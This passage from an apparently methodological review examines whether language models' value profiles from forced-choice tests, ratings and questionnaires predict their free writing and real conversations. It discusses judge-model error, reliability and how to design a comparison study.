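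Because the scenarios are the same in both formats, item selection can't explain the shift. But besides removing the forced choice, the conversation format hides the two options, presents a person's request and requires a judgement about what the reply means. In the nursing home scenario, a model could help the daughter find out how much her mother wants to know, which is neither option. The size of the shift may also depend on the scenarios. Liu and colleagues aimed for scenarios on which models strongly disagree, and a change of format may have less effect where nearly all models lean the same way.

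When the researchers put a detailed ranking of values into the system prompt, the models' behaviour in these conflicts moved 14% closer to that ranking. A forced-choice profile may therefore predict behaviour in conversations poorly if the test and the product use different instructions.

### Rating, choosing and writing

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations of open models on 5,144 situations. The situations came from DailyDilemmas, MoralChoice, Value Portrait (whose items people had rated) and AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 conflicts about the use of AI. Each model rated the available responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing them.

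To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave a model 1 point when it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the other one, and 0.5 when the ratings were tied. A model whose choices were unrelated to its ratings would average 0.5. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to estimate this average, and their median was 0.73. Ties pull the average toward 0.5, so the link between ratings and choices may be stronger when the ratings differ. For example, if 30% of the pairs were tied, an average of 0.73 would mean that the model chose the higher-rated response in about 83% of the other pairs.

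All 17 averages were above 0.5 in each of the four sets of situations, and ten configurations also passed every check for coverage, statistical significance and consistency across sets. This is fairly good evidence of convergent validity, at least for models that follow the answer format. Most of the configurations that failed a check were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and their missing answers are not evidence about their values.

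Models' forced choices match their free writing less closely than they match their ratings. Chetvergov and colleagues turned each model's ratings, choices and written answers into rankings of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security and power. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and written answers, and 0.43 between ratings and written answers. Self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the choices, while benevolence and security ranked highest in the written answers.

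Part of the difference between these correlations may come from the fixed set of options. The ratings and the choices concern the same prewritten responses, with the same value labels. If many of those responses are labelled with benevolence, it can score high in both rankings even for a model that answers at random. Written answers aren't limited to these options. But the main scoring method found no value in 47% of the written answers, so the lower correlations may also reflect missing labels. Chetvergov and colleagues treat the correlations as exploratory because no configuration met their coverage requirement in all four sets.

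The researchers also had the models choose between their own earlier answer and each prewritten response. They scored a comparison as +1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the prewritten response in both, and 0 if its pick changed with the order. The median score among the 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria was 0.79, which means a model with that score picked its own answer in both orders in between 79% and about 90% of comparisons. The models may have preferred their own wording rather than the values behind it. Even so, an ordinary forced-choice item usually compares two replies that the model would reject in favour of one it wrote itself.

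### Questionnaires and the probability of realistic replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two versions of a standard values questionnaire, on which models rate how well descriptions of a person fit them. To avoid labelling free text, they then calculated how likely each model was to produce each of the prewritten replies to 104 real questions in Value Portrait. They scored each value by the average log-probability of the replies that express it. The questionnaire uses ratings rather than forced choices, but the study tests the same assumption, that answers on a test predict what a model writes.

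The rankings from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, but their correlations with the ranking from reply probabilities averaged only 0.31 and 0.28. Models could usually tell which value a questionnaire item measured, but they did little better than chance at identifying the value in the realistic replies. When the researchers reworded the questionnaire items to make the values less obvious, agreement with the reply probabilities rose. This suggests that the questionnaires partly measure how well a model recognises what an item is about.

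However, random error in either measure also lowers a correlation. In classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If we take 0.74 as a rough reliability for the questionnaires and assume the same for the reply probabilities, an observed correlation of 0.30 implies a true correlation of 0.30/0.74 = 0.41. If the reliability of the reply probabilities is only 0.15, the same observed correlation implies a true one of 0.30/√(0.74 × 0.15) = 0.90. An observed correlation of 0.30 could therefore mean that the values expressed in models' replies differ from those in their questionnaire answers, or that the reply probabilities are too noisy to show whether they differ.

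Replies that express the same value were, on average, no closer in probability than replies grouped at random, which suggests such noise. The two models whose probabilities varied most with the value expressed, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, also had the two highest correlations with the longer questionnaire (0.72 and 0.52). This is what one would expect if noise hides some of the agreement, but eight models are too few to establish a pattern.

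Reply probabilities also depend on features unrelated to values. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so longer replies tend to score lower. If the replies that express tradition are longer, tradition will rank lower. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages per fragment, and the agreement between reply probabilities and questionnaires was still significantly lower than the agreement between the questionnaires. Length is therefore not the whole explanation, but other features, such as unusual wording, could also contribute.

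Song and colleagues also found that the questionnaire predicts people's responses to the same replies. But the people rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, while the models' scores came from their probability of writing it. In STONIC, too, ratings agreed better with other responses to prewritten options than with free writing. The comparison would be fairer if the models also rated the replies, or if people wrote their own.

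### Long answers as the comparison standard

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compared the choices that five families of small models made on DailyDilemmas with their long answers. The researchers asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values they preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher. The rankings from choices and long answers correlated only weakly, although models with instruction or preference training were usually more consistent than their base versions. Rankings from five-argument answers also agreed poorly with those from longer ones. If the long answers disagree among themselves, their poor match with the choices is weak evidence against the choices.

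The scoring also makes the selection of data depend on the model's responses, because a value's score is its average position in only the answers that mention it. Suppose a model writes ten arguments per dilemma. If it mentions loyalty in only one dilemma but puts it first, loyalty scores 0.1. If it mentions honesty in every dilemma, always second, honesty scores 0.2 and ranks below loyalty. A score that also counted omissions could easily reverse the order.

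The long answers are also an artificial test, because users rarely ask for a numbered list of arguments in order of preference. They show that the profile depends on the format, but not which format is closer to ordinary use.

### Agreement within a model and between models

These correlations compare the order of values within one model, so they don't show whether a test identifies which models are more honest than others. Suppose two models both put honesty first, kindness second and loyalty third, in their choices and in their writing, so that the two rankings agree perfectly within each model. The first model might still choose honesty on 90% of items and write honestly in 70% of conversations, while the second chooses honesty on 80% of items and writes honestly in 75% of conversations. The first model would then score higher for honesty on the test, even though the second is honest in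 more conversations.

This problem is serious if models have very similar profiles. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten models from different companies and countries had almost identical distributions of values in their responses to scenarios, with correlations of about 1.0. The paper used its own set of scenarios, so the similarity may be smaller on others. If models are that similar, a model's own test results will predict its writing only about as well as the results of another company's model do.

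Researchers can test whether a model's choices predict its own writing better than other models' choices do. Kriegmair and Wulff's study of word ratings used this kind of comparison and found stable differences between models. To compare honesty across models, researchers can also correlate the models' honesty rates on the test with their honesty rates in conversation. That correlation would not change if every model shifted by the same amount between formats, for example by becoming 20 points less protective in conversation.

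### What conversation logs can show

Logs of real conversations are closer to the behaviour a profile is supposed to predict. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. The study used a language model to select the 308,210 conversations (44%) in which the reply required substantial interpretation rather than mainly facts. It then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify the values that Claude's replies expressed. Zhang and colleagues drew their pairs from the resulting list of values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the selected conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%.

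The sample is random, but it is drawn only from one week's users of one company's chat product. Someone studying customer service or coding tools would need other logs. The filter also removes factual conversations, although a model can be honest or dishonest about facts. The logs are therefore a selected set too, even though no test writer invented the situations.

How often a value appears also depends on what people ask. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" was especially common when users wanted relationship advice. If Claude expressed this value in 50% of such conversations and 1% of all others, an increase in relationship advice from 5% to 20% of conversations would raise the value's overall frequency from 3.5% to 10.8%, without any change in Claude's behaviour.

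The value a model expresses most often isn't necessarily the one it favours when values conflict. Most requests for help with a cover letter involve no conflict between helpfulness and honesty, so helpfulness can appear more often in the logs even if the model always puts honesty first when the two conflict. Forced-choice tests measure only choices between conflicting values. To compare test results with behaviour outside the test, researchers would have to find real conversations in which the same values conflict and see which one the reply favours. Conflicts may be uncommon in the logs, since Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, mostly when people asked for harmful or prohibited content.

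Logs of replies also leave out what models do as agents. *AgentHabit* (2026) points out that methods which derive value profiles from model outputs have not linked those profiles to agents' actions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) begins to link the two by having twenty models perform the tasks they choose. This gives their choices consequences, though the models still pick from a pair that the researchers supply.

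### Errors by model judges

Someone has to decide which values a free-text reply expresses, and in large studies this is usually another model. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of honest replies but also labels 20% of dishonest ones as honest. If a model is honest in a share h of conversations, the judge will report

0.9h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.2 + 0.7h.

A model that is honest in 80% of conversations scores 76%, and one that is honest in 60% scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. If humans label a random sample of the replies, researchers can estimate the judge's two error rates and calculate each model's true honesty rate. This works only if the error rates are the same for both models. A judge that is more lenient toward models from its own company could create a gap where none exists.

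*Values in the Wild* used Claude to extract values from conversations with Claude. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness, though it may also recognise the principles behind the replies better than another model would. Human reviewers found the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, but confirming a suggested label is easier than choosing one. When three people independently labelled 200 answers for STONIC, their agreement was only moderate (0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

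The choice of scoring method can also change the profile. STONIC applied five scoring methods to the same written answers. The leading value from each of four methods matched that from the fifth in 31% to 82% of answers, depending on the method. If two scoring methods give different results for the same answer, a mismatch between that answer and a forced choice doesn't show that the model was inconsistent.

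### Stable values or no single profile

One reading of these mismatches is that models have fairly stable values, but the tests measure them badly. On this view, response bias, obvious questionnaire items, unsuitable options and errors by judges hide the agreement, and better measurement would reveal it. The link between ratings and choices in STONIC supports this reading, as does the closer agreement after Song and colleagues reworded their items.

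The other reading is that a model has no single profile. It might favour protecting people from harm when it answers a dilemma about a stranger, but favour respecting people's autonomy when it talks to them directly. This would explain the consistent direction of the shift in ConflictScope better than random error does, although a biased judge could also produce such a shift. The results from Röttger and colleagues suggest an intermediate position, because the models they tested gave the same opinion on some propositions regardless of the prompt's wording, but not on others.

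Forced choices can also make weak preferences look firm. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in abstract questions and in the AIRiskDilemmas. The two rankings agreed much more closely when the abstract questions allowed "equal" or "depends" and the researchers left those answers out. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This fits the idea that models have some firm priorities and that forcing them to choose where they have none adds noise.

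But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models have no clear ranking of all 16 values in concrete situations. Some of the fall may come from a lack of data, because if a model stays neutral on 99% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 30 remain for ranking 16 values. Those 30 are also a selected set. Counting the neutral answers, as with refusals, would help to distinguish weak preferences from missing data.

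Researchers need to measure each format twice to separate the two readings. They could draw a random sample of real situations, split it in half, and have many models both choose an option and write a response in every situation. Several judges, checked against human labels, would score the written responses. The researchers could then correlate the models' honesty rates between the two halves within each format, and between the two formats. The table shows three possible results.

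| Choices, half 1 with half 2 | Writing, half 1 with half 2 | Choices with writing | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | One profile largely covers both formats |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Each format has its own stable profile |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | The writing scores are too noisy to tell |

In the last row, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, so even perfect underlying agreement would produce a correlation of only 0.30. The researchers could then collect more replies per situation and improve the judging. If the writing scores still weren't repeatable, the models probably don't differ reliably in how honestly they write. The study would need far more than twelve models, because with twelve, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.75.

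Values would still be measurable in the case described in the second row. If a model is reliably less protective in conversation than on a test, researchers can describe both patterns and rely on the one that matches how the model will be used. They would still have to check whether the conversational pattern holds across topics and instructions, since these could also change how protective the model is.
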